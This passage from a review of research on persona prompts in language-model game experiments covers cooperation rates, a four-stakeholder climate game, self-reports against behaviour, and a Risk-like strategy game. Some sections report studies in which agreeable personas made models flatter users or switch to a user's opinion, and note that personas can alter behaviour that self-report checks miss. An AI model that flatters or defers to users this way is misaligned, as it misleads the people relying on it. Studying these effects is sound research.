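In other games, an altruistic persona has a large effect when the model gives or cooperates little without it. In Phelps and Russell's dictator game, the control group gave only 18%, and altruistic personas gave 26 percentage points more. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the control group already cooperated in 56% of rounds, and the same personas raised that rate by 11 percentage points.

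### Twenty characters and a talkative partner

Leon and colleagues used the 20 biographies described earlier, the largest cast in this group of experiments. Four small open models (Ministral 3 3B, Phi-4 14B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 E4B) each played every character at two temperatures, for 20 × 4 × 2 = 160 sessions of 15 rounds each. Their partner was GPT-4.1 mini, which was prompted on how to talk but not on how to play. In each round, the two players exchanged a message and then both chose to split (cooperate) or steal (defect). The temperature varied only in the conversation, and the models made their choices at temperature 0.

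Both players split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds. One player stole while the other split in fewer than 11%. Phi-4 and Ministral split in every round of most sessions, regardless of temperature. The two Gemma models varied more and sometimes retaliated or permanently stopped cooperating after a theft.

Characters in the "prosocial" and "principled" groups cooperated most consistently. Self-interested characters stole more often, but the "analytical" group had the lowest share of mutual splitting. Analytical and self-interested characters also did most of the stealing from partners who split.

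The result about analytical characters is the most surprising and the least secure. It comes from 16 sessions with two characters: Rita, a detached philosophy student who analyses before she acts, and André, an economics student who would rather risk a lot to win a lot. Eight of those sessions used Phi-4 or Ministral, which rarely did anything but split, so most of the difference probably comes from the other eight, which used Gemma models. Each combination of character, model and temperature was run only once, so we can't tell how much the outcome would vary between runs.

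The group labels are also weakly supported. They rest on Claude Opus 4.6's ratings, and nobody tested whether the models that played the characters would have rated them the same way. "Analytical" here means high in openness, a trait that covers curiosity and imagination and doesn't obviously describe a gambler.

The most serious gap is that Leon and colleagues report no sessions without a persona, so we can't tell whether the characters changed how much the model cooperated. Comparing the groups shows only that some characters cooperated more than others.

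The prompt also encouraged the models to stay in character, with an instruction to decide "based on who you are, not what seems fair". One biography, of an unemployed man with debts, says that he needs every point he can get. Cooperation was still high, but the partner had no fixed policy, so a friendly conversation could have led both sides to cooperate. Ministral also often revealed its decision at the end of its message. A scripted partner, as in the experiments of Phelps and Russell or Sakai and colleagues, would have separated the character's conduct from the partner's.

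All the sessions were in European Portuguese, and the language used can change how models play. In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) built software for such comparisons and tested "cooperative" and "selfish" agents on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin. Native speakers checked the translations of the game and the personality. The results depended on the model, the language and the personality, and sometimes differed greatly from what game theory predicts. According to Leon and colleagues, a later study by largely the same team found more cooperation in English than in Arabic or Mandarin.

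Buscemi and colleagues paired two cooperative agents, two selfish ones or one of each, so they too compared personas with each other more than with a baseline. They also varied how tempting defection is, a strength of the design because it helps show whether a "selfish" agent at least responds to incentives. By the formula used earlier for the repeated game, a player has a selfish reason to cooperate if its discount factor is at least 0.25 in the mild version, 0.33 in the conventional one and 0.63 in the harsh one. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) extends the software to a public goods game with several players.

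### Does agreeableness invite exploitation?

A player is exploited when it cooperates and the other defects. With the standard payoffs, each time a player cooperates with an unconditional defector, it earns 1 point less than if it had defected, and the defector earns 4 more. Against a random opponent, cooperating earns an average of 1.5 points less per round than defecting.

Sakai and colleagues found that GPT-4o, with agreeableness set to 5, cooperated with the defector and the random player more than under any other setting and had its lowest average score. GPT-5 also cooperated more with them, but the increase was smaller. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering (2025)* also reports that agreeableness made models easier to exploit, when researchers induced the trait through the models' internal activations.

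A ceiling effect explains part of this. GPT-3.5 already cooperated at high rates with opponents that cooperated or reciprocated, and those rates barely changed when it received its own personality scores. It could cooperate much more only with opponents that didn't reciprocate. In a model like that, almost any prompt that raises cooperation will also let opponents exploit it more, even if the prompt has nothing to do with being gullible.

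Without a persona, GPT-5 often cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. When given its own personality scores, it cooperated almost all the time with the three cooperative or reciprocating opponents. Against tit for tat, cooperating in the last round too means giving up only 2 of a possible 32 points. Sakai and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so the result might differ with more reasoning.

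Leon and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Their prosocial and principled characters were exploited least, while the self-interested and analytical ones stole more and were stolen from slightly more often. The characters' partner seldom stole from anyone who split, so splitting was safe. The partner may also have retaliated against characters who stole. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether agreeable agents can survive among exploitative ones.

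A cooperative prompt can still produce a strategy that retaliates. In the experiment by Willis and colleagues, the cooperative strategies mostly opened by cooperating and then played something like tit for tat. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 2.09 points a round against them, while the cooperative strategies earned 1.55. The aggressor won each match, but it would have earned 3.00 by cooperating. Claude's aggressive strategies barely won, with 1.42 points against 1.41. Sakai and colleagues' prompt used the word "trusting", which leaves much less room for retaliation than "cooperative" does.

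Retaliation works less well in larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for three group games with either a "collective" or a "selfish" attitude. To avoid depending on a single word, they used four synonyms for each, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for "collective". In their public goods game, each point contributed is doubled and shared equally among all n players, so the contributor gets back 2/n points, a net loss of 0.5 points in a group of 4 and 0.97 in a group of 64. Players see only how many others contributed, so withholding a contribution punishes the contributors along with the free riders.

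They then simulated 512 users who tend to copy the model and attitude of users who earn higher rewards. In larger groups, the selfish attitude became dominant and the total reward fell. A user who chooses a collective persona may thus help everyone while giving other users a reason to choose a selfish one.

The difference between the strategies produced under the two attitudes varied by model and was smallest for Gemini. For Claude and Gemini, it was much smaller in the common-pool game than in the other two games. This is probably because even a selfish player gains by leaving some of the stock to regrow, so selfish players and those concerned for the group would make some of the same moves.

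Playing an agreeable character can also make a model more likely to agree with users' opinions. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small open models play 275 characters, who heard users' opinions and were asked to agree. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed more often, with a correlation of up to 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. The largest model, GPT-OSS 20B, showed the reverse. The smallest, Qwen 3 0.6B, agreed every time with or without a persona, so a more agreeable character could not raise its rate of agreement (a ceiling effect).

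Shah and colleagues found that agreeable characters flattered users more than disagreeable ones did, but that adopting a character made Llama 3.1 8B flatter users much less on average. The plain model, their baseline, agreed 36% of the time, while its characters agreed an average of 5% of the time.

### How people with these traits play

People high in agreeableness also tend to cooperate more, and researchers have linked the trait to a greater risk of being exploited. Kagel and McGee found in 2014 that agreeable people were more likely to cooperate in the early rounds of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The effect in language models therefore has the same direction as in people.

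The size of the effect is unlike that seen in people. Changing the agreeableness score in the prompt took GPT-4o and GPT-5 from frequent cooperation to none. Human agreeableness scores average 3.66 with a standard deviation of 0.72, so a score of 1 is 3.7 standard deviations below the average. Hardly anyone is that disagreeable, so no experiment with ordinary volunteers could include enough such people to show how they play. Phelps and Russell point to another difference between models and people. A review of human play in repeated games found that strategic considerations, such as the chance that the game will continue, affected cooperation more reliably than traits such as altruism did.

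The effects of the other traits on people and models don't match well either. Lönnqvist and colleagues found in 2011 that people low in neuroticism and high in openness cooperated more in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but changing those two scores had little effect on how much Sakai and colleagues' models cooperated. The human result held only when players could win real money. Personality did not predict people's choices in a hypothetical version of the game, which is the only kind language models play.

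## What happens when the persona and the payoffs point in different directions?

Groups of language models with stakeholder personas have rarely reached the selfish outcome that the payoffs favoured, even when the prompt included the payoffs. The main evidence comes from an experiment that scored four agents together, so a single agent that kept to its role could decide the result. The experiment also doesn't show that personas stop models from reasoning, because an agent told to press for climate action may just be following its prompt.

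### Four stakeholders and two target outcomes

Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Personas Override Payoffs*, had models play a one-shot game about environmental policy. Each of the four players chooses between a green option and a selfish one:

| Player | Green option | Selfish option |
|---|---|---|
| Industrialist | Invest in clean production | Pollute |
| Government | Regulate | Leave the rules as they are |
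| Activist | Campaign | Save resources and wait |
| Citizen | Pay more for green products | Buy cheap products |

Four players each make a green or selfish choice, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations. The two that matter most are the "Green Transition", in which all four choose green, and the "Tragedy of the Commons", in which all four choose selfishly.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad used 53 scenarios, each with a payoff table and a matching story written by GPT-5-mini. In the 41 green scenarios, such as a water crisis, the all-green outcome is a Nash equilibrium (no player gains by switching alone) and the all-selfish outcome is not. In the other 12, the tragedy scenarios, such as hyperinflation, only the all-selfish outcome of the two is a Nash equilibrium.

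In one tragedy scenario, a debt crisis, the industrialist earns 9.5 to 15 points by polluting and −0.5 to 3 by producing cleanly, so polluting is better whatever the others do. "Tragedy" is an odd name for this player's position, because the industrialist gets 15 points if all four players choose selfishly and only 3 if they all choose green.

The experiment varied whether the agents had personas or were just numbered players, and whether the prompt showed the payoffs for all 16 combinations or left the agents to infer them from the story. The activist's persona begins "You coordinate civil society pressure for ambitious climate action." The citizen's persona is slightly future-oriented, though the game has only one round. It mentions that green products cost more now but bring cleaner communities in the long term.

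Each of four open models played every scenario five times in each condition, giving 205 green games and 60 tragedy games per model and condition. Software checked whether the four choices in each game formed an equilibrium, and the equilibrium rate is the share of games in which they did.

### When did the groups reach an equilibrium?

In the tragedy scenarios, agents with personas almost never reached a Nash equilibrium. The rate was 0% for every model, with payoffs shown or hidden, except for Qwen-7B with hidden payoffs, which reached 6.7%. Removing the personas made no difference while the payoffs stayed hidden. When Manoranjan and Gaikwad removed the personas and also showed the payoffs, the rate rose to 65% for Qwen-7B and 90% for Qwen-32B but stayed at 0% for Llama-8B and Mistral-7B.

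The green scenarios gave nearly the opposite result:

| Model | Personas, payoffs hidden | Personas, payoffs shown | No personas, payoffs hidden | No personas, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 100% | 99.5% | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 90.2% | 98.0% | 50.2% |
| Qwen-7B | 95.6% | 97.6% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Qwen-32B | 89.3% | 74.6% | 96.1% | 16.6% |

Without personas, showing the payoffs took Qwen-32B from 96.1% to 16.6%. With personas, it lowered the rate only from 89.3% to 74.6%.

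This fall doesn't fit well with the idea that a model reasons strategically once its persona is removed. The payoffs in these scenarios support the green outcome, so a model good at finding equilibria should do well in both kinds of scenario. An agent that always chose the selfish option would score 100% in the tragedy scenarios and 0% in the green ones. Qwen-32B's scores of 90% and 16.6% look more like that agent's than a skilled player's. But a skilled player could still miss the green equilibrium if it expected the others not to cooperate, so the scores alone don't rule out good reasoning.

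Manoranjan and Gaikwad also report that over 99% of the equilibria reached with personas were Green Transitions. This adds little to the rates above, because groups with personas reached almost no equilibria in the tragedy scenarios. Nearly all of their equilibria therefore had to come from the green scenarios.

### One score for four agents

A joint score makes small changes in individual behaviour look large. If each of four agents independently picks the equilibrium action with probability p, all four do so with probability p⁴:

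| Each agent picks the equilibrium action | All four do |
|---|---|
| 99% | 96% |
| 95% | 81% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 64% | 17% |

The first and last rows are close to Qwen-32B's two rates in the green scenarios without personas. A drop of about 80 percentage points in the joint score could therefore come from a drop of 35 points in how often each agent chooses green. This assumes the agents are equally likely to choose green and all-green is the only equilibrium, which may not hold in every scenario.

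A joint score of 0% is even less informative, because very different behavior can produce it. The group would never reach the all-selfish equilibrium if all four agents always chose green. It would also score 0% if the industrialist, the government and the citizen always chose selfishly and the activist always campaigned, even though three quarters of the group's choices would match that equilibrium.

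Manoranjan and Gaikwad's log of outcomes helps to tell these cases apart. It gives the share of tragedy games in which all four agents chose green:

| Model | Personas, payoffs hidden | No personas, payoffs hidden | Payoffs shown, with or without personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 45% | 27% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 22% | 0% |
| Qwen-32B | 32% | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen-7B | 28% | 18% | 0% |

When the payoffs were hidden, the personas made an all-green outcome 10 to 37 points more common. But once the payoffs were visible, groups with personas never all chose green. They never all chose selfishly either, since that would have counted as an equilibrium, so every one of these games ended with a mix of green and selfish choices.

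Some agents did respond to the payoffs despite their personas. In one published example, Qwen-7B played the industrialist with a persona and visible payoffs, and it polluted because polluting offered 15 or 14 points. "Override" is therefore too strong a word for the personas' effect here. The log warrants some caution, because it records no all-selfish outcomes even in the condition where Qwen-32B reached an equilibrium in 54 of 60 tragedy games.

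Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction among models can also strengthen individual biases, create new ones or reverse individual preferences, depending on group size. Manoranjan and Gaikwad's agents could not influence one another because they chose simultaneously in a single round. The magnification in their results therefore comes from the scoring.

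### Following instructions or failing to reason?

In game theory, a payoff table is supposed to include everything a player cares about. A persona prompt adds a second description of what the player cares about, which can conflict with the table. Suppose a model is told to play an activist, and the table gives it 5 points for waiting and 3 for campaigning, while the persona implies that campaigning is worth another 4 points for its own sake. Campaigning is then worth 7 points and is the rational choice, but an experimenter who scores the game from the table alone will record it as a failure.

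In the first version of their paper, Manoranjan and Gaikwad treated equilibrium as a test of whether models can reason strategically. In the later version, published as *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, they mostly describe the result as a lack of "payoff-aligned behavior". They also accept that personas can be useful when a designer wants agents to act on values.

Obedience is a less obvious explanation for the industrialist persona. In one game with hidden payoffs, Qwen-7B recognised that polluting would pay more in the short term during an economic crisis, but chose clean production, reasoning that an industrialist must balance profit with long-term sustainability and corporate responsibility. It may have drawn these concerns from its general picture of how respectable companies talk.

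The prompt for agents without personas told them to "Choose an action based on the payoff information provided", but the activist's and citizen's personas contain no such instruction. Removing the personas therefore also added an instruction to follow the payoffs. This could explain why removing them mattered only when the payoffs were visible, since agents couldn't follow the instruction otherwise. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same instruction.

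One of the seven persona prompts that Manoranjan and Gaikwad tested comes close to setting the persona against the payoffs. It kept the personas but told agents to maximise their payoff and use the persona only for style. Another replaced the role names with synonyms, such as "Business Leader" for "Industrialist". A third exaggerated the characters, with an uncompromising activist, a government focused on re-election and a citizen who doubts that green products are worth the extra cost.

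The payoffs-first prompt could have settled the question. If it had raised the equilibrium rate in the tragedy scenarios, that would probably have meant that agents with ordinary personas could work out the payoffs but put their roles first. If the rate had stayed near zero, then probably either the persona was interfering with the reasoning or the models couldn't use the table at all. But Manoranjan and Gaikwad report only how many different outcomes the seven prompts produced in each scenario, which was 2.2 to 2.4 on average and 5 at most, so we can't tell which prompt led to which outcome.

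Even these averages are hard to interpret, because running the same prompt seven times can also produce different outcomes. The paper's statistical test compares the four models with one another and shows no significant difference in how much their outcomes vary. To show that the wording caused the variation, the researchers would have to compare the seven prompts with seven runs of one prompt.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad also counted words in the models' written reasoning. Qwen-32B used many more strategic terms when it could see the payoffs and had no persona. But Llama-8B and Mistral-7B also used a lot of game-theoretic vocabulary when they saw the payoffs, and never reached an equilibrium in the tragedy scenarios. The researchers' categories are also questionable because words about the long term count as a sign of payoff-based reasoning, although the industrialist above used such words to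 justify giving up profit.

In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues object to equilibrium benchmarks more generally because these overlook how deeply a model reasons and how it arrives at a choice. It would help to ask each agent, before it chooses, which option has the higher payoff for it, given what it expects the others to do. An activist that answers correctly and then campaigns anyway is acting on its role, while one that answers incorrectly has misread the payoff table. Asking the same question without the persona would show whether the persona caused the mistake.

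Dash, Reymond and colleagues report in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* that models with assigned personas can reason towards conclusions that suit the persona's identity, as people often do.

### Larger and newer models

Manoranjan and Gaikwad tested four models, all from 2024 or earlier and none larger than 32 billion parameters, and leave larger ones to future work. A stronger model would probably have less trouble with a table of 16 combinations. But it might also follow its persona more faithfully, so it would not necessarily put the payoffs first. As described earlier, even GPT-5, when given a very agreeable persona, cooperated more with a player that always defected.

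*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tests a different kind of conflict by combining cooperative and selfish personas with payoffs of different sizes. It covers five models, including versions of Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Grok. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change which choice is best, so a player who only wanted points would play the same way at every scale.

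When the payoffs were a tenth of their normal size or smaller, all five models cooperated more when given the selfish persona than when given the cooperative one. Qwen and Grok did this at every scale. A selfish player can have a good reason to cooperate in a repeated game, but that reason is just as strong for small payoffs as for large ones. The cause of the reversal is unknown. It suggests that newer models don't simply rank persona and payoffs one above the other, since the size of the payoffs can change the persona's effect.

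Chess makes it easier to compare persona and success because a move can be good or bad regardless of the player's style. *Do Prompted Strategic Personas Influence Decision Making in Large Language Models?* gave a model aggressive, defensive and materialist personas. The defensive persona chose the same move as the neutral prompt only 17% of the time, yet it played the best chess, with 70.5% of its moves rated good or best. The aggressive persona attacked the most but played less accurately than the neutral prompt. So a persona can change most of a model's decisions without making them worse, if its habits suit the game.

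### When the persona's author settles the result

Suppose a ministry runs the tragedy scenarios on Mistral-7B to find out whether support for green policy would survive an economic crisis. All four stakeholders choose green in 58% of games with personas and hidden payoffs, in 22% without personas, and in none with visible payoffs. The crisis is the same each time, so the differences come from the ministry's prompts.

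Real policy exercises also combine personas with rewards. In the emergency-preparedness simulation in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), each agent's prompt contains a persona, a set of rewards and the latest news, and the agent can then decide to pass on information or to evacuate. If most agents leave early, the reason could be the warning, the rewards or a cautious persona, and an official who wants to improve the warning needs to know which.

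Negotiations are especially prone to this problem. A designer who describes the activist as uncompromising has largely decided that the talks will fail. Li, Liu and Feng, in *From Single to Societal*, study how an agent's persona affects the way other agents receive its opinion. If a persona makes an agent more persuasive, the designer has given one side a less visible advantage without changing its arguments.

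A simulated stakeholder may be realistic even when it follows its role against its payoffs. Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, point out that people act on identity and context as well as rational deliberation. They found that models given extended life stories more closely matched human studies of social dilemmas. A real activist might well campaign at a personal loss, and a simulation in which activists never did so would be a poor guide to politics. The designer needs evidence that real activists would campaign about as often as the simulated ones. An equilibrium rate can't provide that, because it only compares the agents with the payoff table.

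Manoranjan and Gaikwad recommend that developers document their personas, test several versions and avoid presenting the output as a neutral simulation. Developers can also reverse the payoffs while keeping the personas fixed, then change the personas while keeping the payoffs fixed. If the outcome depends on the personas and hardly at all on the payoffs, a ministry can't use the simulation to predict how a new tax or subsidy would change behaviour.

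Another option is to use a formal model alongside the language models. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) discusses empirical game-theoretic analysis, which simulates many different agents and then looks for equilibria in the results. Where the formal model and the language models give different results, the designer knows which persona prompts to examine first.

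## Does a model that talks in character also play in character?

Models often talk in character without acting in character. In psychological tasks, persona prompts change what models say about themselves far more than what they do. In a board game of conquest, characters described as strategic played better, but mainly when software rather than the model turned their questionnaire answers into priorities for the game.

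The quickest way to check a persona prompt is to ask the model about its own character or intentions. The answers are called self-reports. A developer who has described a purchasing agent as prudent can have it fill in a questionnaire within seconds, while judging its purchases could take months. The check is useful only if the agent's answers predict its purchases.

### Questionnaire scores rise, conduct hardly moves

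Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared self-reports with behaviour in 12 post-trained models, ranging from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models filled in a Big Five questionnaire and another about self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. They also did four tasks adapted from psychology:

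- Risk-taking: The model decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Each good card adds points, while a bad card costs points and ends the game.
- Sycophancy: The model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma. It then sees the same dilemma with a user's opinion in favour of the opposite answer, and answers again. The score is how often it switches.
- Honesty: The model answers a factual question and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. It is later shown its answer and rates its confidence again.
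- Social bias: The model assigns words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two groups, such as Black and White.

These tasks are mostly not strategic games. Only the card task has points, and no task's result depends on an opponent's moves.

Without a trait persona, the models' self-reports were fairly steady. Post-training had reduced the variation in their Big Five answers by 40%. But the answers predicted the models' behavior poorly. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction psychologists have found in people, about what chance would produce. Qwen3-235B was the only model clearly above chance, with 82% of all its links in the human direction.

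Han and colleagues then added an agreeable persona for the sycophancy task ("You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate") and a disciplined one for the card task ("You are a character who is disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented"). They tried three ways of phrasing each prompt and three sets of adjectives.

Their analysis uses a model's scores to predict whether it had the persona. If a persona changes a score a lot, that score is a good predictor. The table shows the factor by which the odds that the model had the persona are multiplied when a score is one standard deviation higher. A factor of 1 means that the score doesn't help predict the persona.

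| Persona | Score | Factor, across the three phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 37 to 81 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | 0.95 to 1.4 |
| Disciplined | Self-reported self-regulation | 9 to 18 |
| Disciplined | Cards turned over | 0.87 to 1.2 |

The personas were easy to detect in the questionnaire answers but barely detectable in behaviour. The link with sycophancy was statistically significant for some phrasings but always small. The number of cards was never significantly linked to the disciplined persona.

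### Should the personas have changed these tasks?

A persona can only show in a task where the character would act differently from the plain model. It isn't obvious that a disciplined character would do so in the card task, because the prompt also gives the goal of maximising total points. Suppose that 29 cards are worth 10 points each and 3 cost 50 points. If p is the chance that the next card is bad, turning it over is worthwhile as long as

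10(1 − p) > 50p, so p < 1/6

After 14 good cards, 3 of the 18 remaining cards are bad, so p has reached 1/6 and the player should stop. A disciplined, goal-oriented player would aim for 14 cards, and so would any other player who wanted the most points and could calculate when to stop. People with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks, but none of the persona's adjectives is about risk.

The agreeable persona is more clearly connected to giving way to a user. But Han and colleagues only tried to make the models more agreeable, which post-training had already done to some extent. In the cooperation games described earlier, lowering a model's agreeableness had a much larger effect than raising it, so a stubborn, quarrelsome persona might also have changed sycophancy more. Shah and colleagues compared characters across the whole range of agreeableness and found the expected link with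 sycophancy in most of their models.

The format may also have weakened the effects. The models had to answer with a single number or a yes or no, and Han and colleagues left reasoning models to future work. Tak and colleagues found with emotion prompts that reasoning can greatly change a prompt's effect. Han and colleagues also pooled the 12 models in their analysis, so a persona that made some models more sycophantic and others less so would appear to have no effect.

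The experiment shows that a large change in questionnaire scores is no evidence of a change in conduct, which is a problem for anyone who uses a questionnaire to confirm that a persona prompt has worked. The result doesn't rule out that personas sometimes affect conduct.

### Asking about the behaviour itself

A broad questionnaire may be the wrong tool for predicting a particular behaviour. Someone can be cautious in general and still gamble at cards, and even in people the correlation between a Big Five trait and a particular behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. People's stated intention to do a specific thing is a much better predictor of whether they do it, with a correlation of about 0.47.

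Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore compared Big Five questions with questions about the behaviour itself. They used 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, and the same four kinds of task. The behaviour questions come from the theory of planned behaviour, which says that people's attitude to an act, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control shape their intention, and that intention shapes what they do. A typical Big Five statement is "I see myself as someone who is cautious". The matching behaviour statement is "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully".

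Each set of specific questions covered one of two policies for the task. In the card task, the policies were avoiding losses and seeking gains. In the sycophancy task, they were judging independently and deferring when uncertain. Kocielnik and colleagues ran every model 27 times with each policy, varying the temperature, the random seed and a generic system prompt. For each model, they then correlated its answers with its behaviour across the 54 runs. They never told a model to act in line with its answers.

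When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted models' behavior about as well as they predict people's, with an average correlation of 0.40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. Even the best Big Five trait for each of these tasks reached a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. Three of the 88 Big Five correlations for individual models were statistically significant, when about four would be expected by chance, and two of the three ran in the wrong direction.

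The results varied widely between models, though. Over all four tasks, the average correlation between answers to the specific questions and behaviour was 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So a developer can't assume that questions that predict one model's behaviour will predict another's, even if both models come from the same company.

Social bias was the exception among the tasks, with a correlation of −0.59. Models sorted the words slightly more stereotypically in the runs where they had expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias.

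### A questionnaire is also a prompt

Part of the 0.40 comes from the questions changing the behaviour that they were supposed to predict. Once a model has answered questions about seeking gains, both the questions and its answers are in the text from which it generates its next choice. Kocielnik and colleagues' averages show how much this matters:

| Earlier in the same conversation | Cards turned over, out of 32 | Switches to the user's opinion |
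|---|---|---|
| No questionnaire | 8.9 | 55% |
| Questions about avoiding losses, or about judging independently | 8.1 | 0% |
| Questions about seeking gains, or about deferring when uncertain | 18.9 | 43% |
| Big Five questionnaire | 13.2 | 17% |

Questions about seeking gains more than doubled the number of cards models turned over, and questions about independent judgement eliminated sycophancy. The Big Five questionnaire also changed behaviour, although it has no questions about cards or moral dilemmas.

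A researcher might give a model a persona, use a questionnaire to confirm that the model has adopted it, and then start the game in the same conversation. The questionnaire could then change the model's play more than the persona does. Researchers can avoid this by giving the questionnaire in a separate conversation that begins with the same persona prompt.

Kocielnik and colleagues also compared answers from one conversation with behaviour in another, which is closer to how a developer would use a questionnaire to predict what an agent will do later. The table shows correlations for the intention questions, except for honesty, where it uses the attitude questions.

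| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the questionnaire was in a separate conversation, the models' answers about sycophancy no longer predicted their behaviour. Their answers stayed fairly consistent between conversations, but their behaviour changed because it had depended on the questionnaire being there. The honesty questions kept most of their predictive value. Across all tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still gave answers that clearly predicted their behaviour. For Qwen3-235B, the link fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

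### Personas steady the answers but not the link

The runs so far varied only technical settings, which give a model no particular character to maintain from one conversation to the next. A persona might give it one, so Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 characters from PersonaHub, a large collection of short, computer-written descriptions of people. They chose characters that were as different from one another as possible.

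The personas did make the model's self-reports more consistent. The correlation between its openness scores in two separate conversations rose from 0.01 with the technical settings to 0.61 with the personas. Answers to the specific questions also became steadier.

But the personas did not make the models' answers a better guide to their behaviour in a separate conversation. None of the nine models that had lacked a clear positive link between answers and behaviour gained one. In Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, which already had such a link, the correlation fell by 0.25 and 0.15 respectively. For sycophancy, the correlation rose only from −0.07 to 0.09, and for honesty it fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

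Personas can change behaviour even when the correlation between self-reports and play is near zero. Suppose a model turns over 6 cards as a nurse and 15 as a pilot, but describes itself as equally careful in both roles. The personas would then have a large effect on play, and a developer who relied on self-reports would miss it. This possibility therefore matters more for oversight than a persona with no effect.

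### World conquest with fifty personas

Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025), in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, studied the same question in a game with an opponent. The game, PERIL, is their version of the board game Risk. Players occupy regions on a map, receive new units each turn, attack neighbouring regions and move units between their own. A player wins by occupying every region.

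Licato and colleagues wanted characters who differed a lot in how well they might play. They drew 175,000 descriptions at random from PersonaHub, and GPT-4o-mini rated each from −1 to 1 on five features:

- whether the character is a strategic thinker
- whether the character has military experience
- whether the character is likely to do well at PERIL
- whether the character takes risks
- whether the text describes actions or a background

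They then searched for the set P of 50 personas that maximises

∏ᶠ Σₚ (fₚ − f̄)²

where fₚ is persona p's rating on feature f and f̄ is the average rating in the set. The sum measures how much the personas differ on one feature. Because the formula multiplies the five sums together, a set scores badly if its members are nearly alike on any of the features. The final 50 include a retired CIA officer, several generals, a genealogist, a toddler and a rare species of bird.

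The language model sets the character's priorities before a game of PERIL, and software then plays the game. One such priority is to attack when the character has at least twice as many units as the defender. Each priority has a weight from 0 to 100, with a default of 5. During the game, the software lists the legal moves, scores them using the weights, and picks one at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. The character therefore can't change its priorities in response to what its opponent does.

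Licato and colleagues compared two ways of setting the weights. In the direct method, the model receives the persona, the rules and the list of priorities, and assigns a number to each priority. In the questionnaire method, the model rates how true statements are of its character, without seeing the priorities, and a fixed formula converts the answers into weights. GPT-4 drafted the questionnaire and the researchers edited it.

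### From one answer to a move

One of the statements is "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions." The model chooses one of four answers, worth −2 (very false), −1, 1 or 2 points (very true). The formula adds these points to five priorities, including placing units in regions with no enemy neighbours, and subtracts them from five opposite priorities, including placing units next to an enemy.

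Suppose that four statements affect the priority for regions without enemy neighbours, so the highest possible total is 8 points. A cautious genealogist has collected 2 points from the other three statements and now answers "very true" to this one, for a total of 4. The formula divides the total by the maximum to get a share s, here 4/8 = 0.5. When s is positive, the weight is

w = 5 + 47.5s = 5 + 47.5 × 0.5 = 28.75

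If the genealogist had answered "very false", the total would have been 2 − 2 = 0 and the weight would have stayed at the default of 5.

Suppose the opposite priority has the opposite total. After "very true", it has −4 points and a weight of at most 5. If the genealogist can place the next unit in either a quiet region or a border region, and only these two priorities apply, it chooses the quiet region at least 28.75/(28.75 + 5) = 85% of the time. After "very false", both weights are 5, so the chance is 50%.

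A unit in a quiet region can't attack anyone until it moves, so this preference probably leads to losses in a race to conquer the map. The model's answer doesn't have to take this into account, only whether a cautious genealogist would agree with the statement.

For negative totals, the formula printed in the paper lowers a weight from 5 to no lower than 4.9. The software can't have followed this formula exactly. Weights between 4.9 and 52.5 could differ by a factor of at most 11, but GPT-4o's questionnaire weights for one pair of opposite priorities differed by an average factor of about 52. The software presumably cut the weights of unpopular priorities much further, which would make the questionnaire affect play more than in this example.

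### Did strategic characters win?

Licato and colleagues ran 49 rounds of 25 two-player games, or 1,225 games per run, pairing the 50 characters at random in each round. They scored the players' results with TrueSkill, a system similar to the Elo ratings used in chess, and checked whether characters rated higher for strategic thinking did better.

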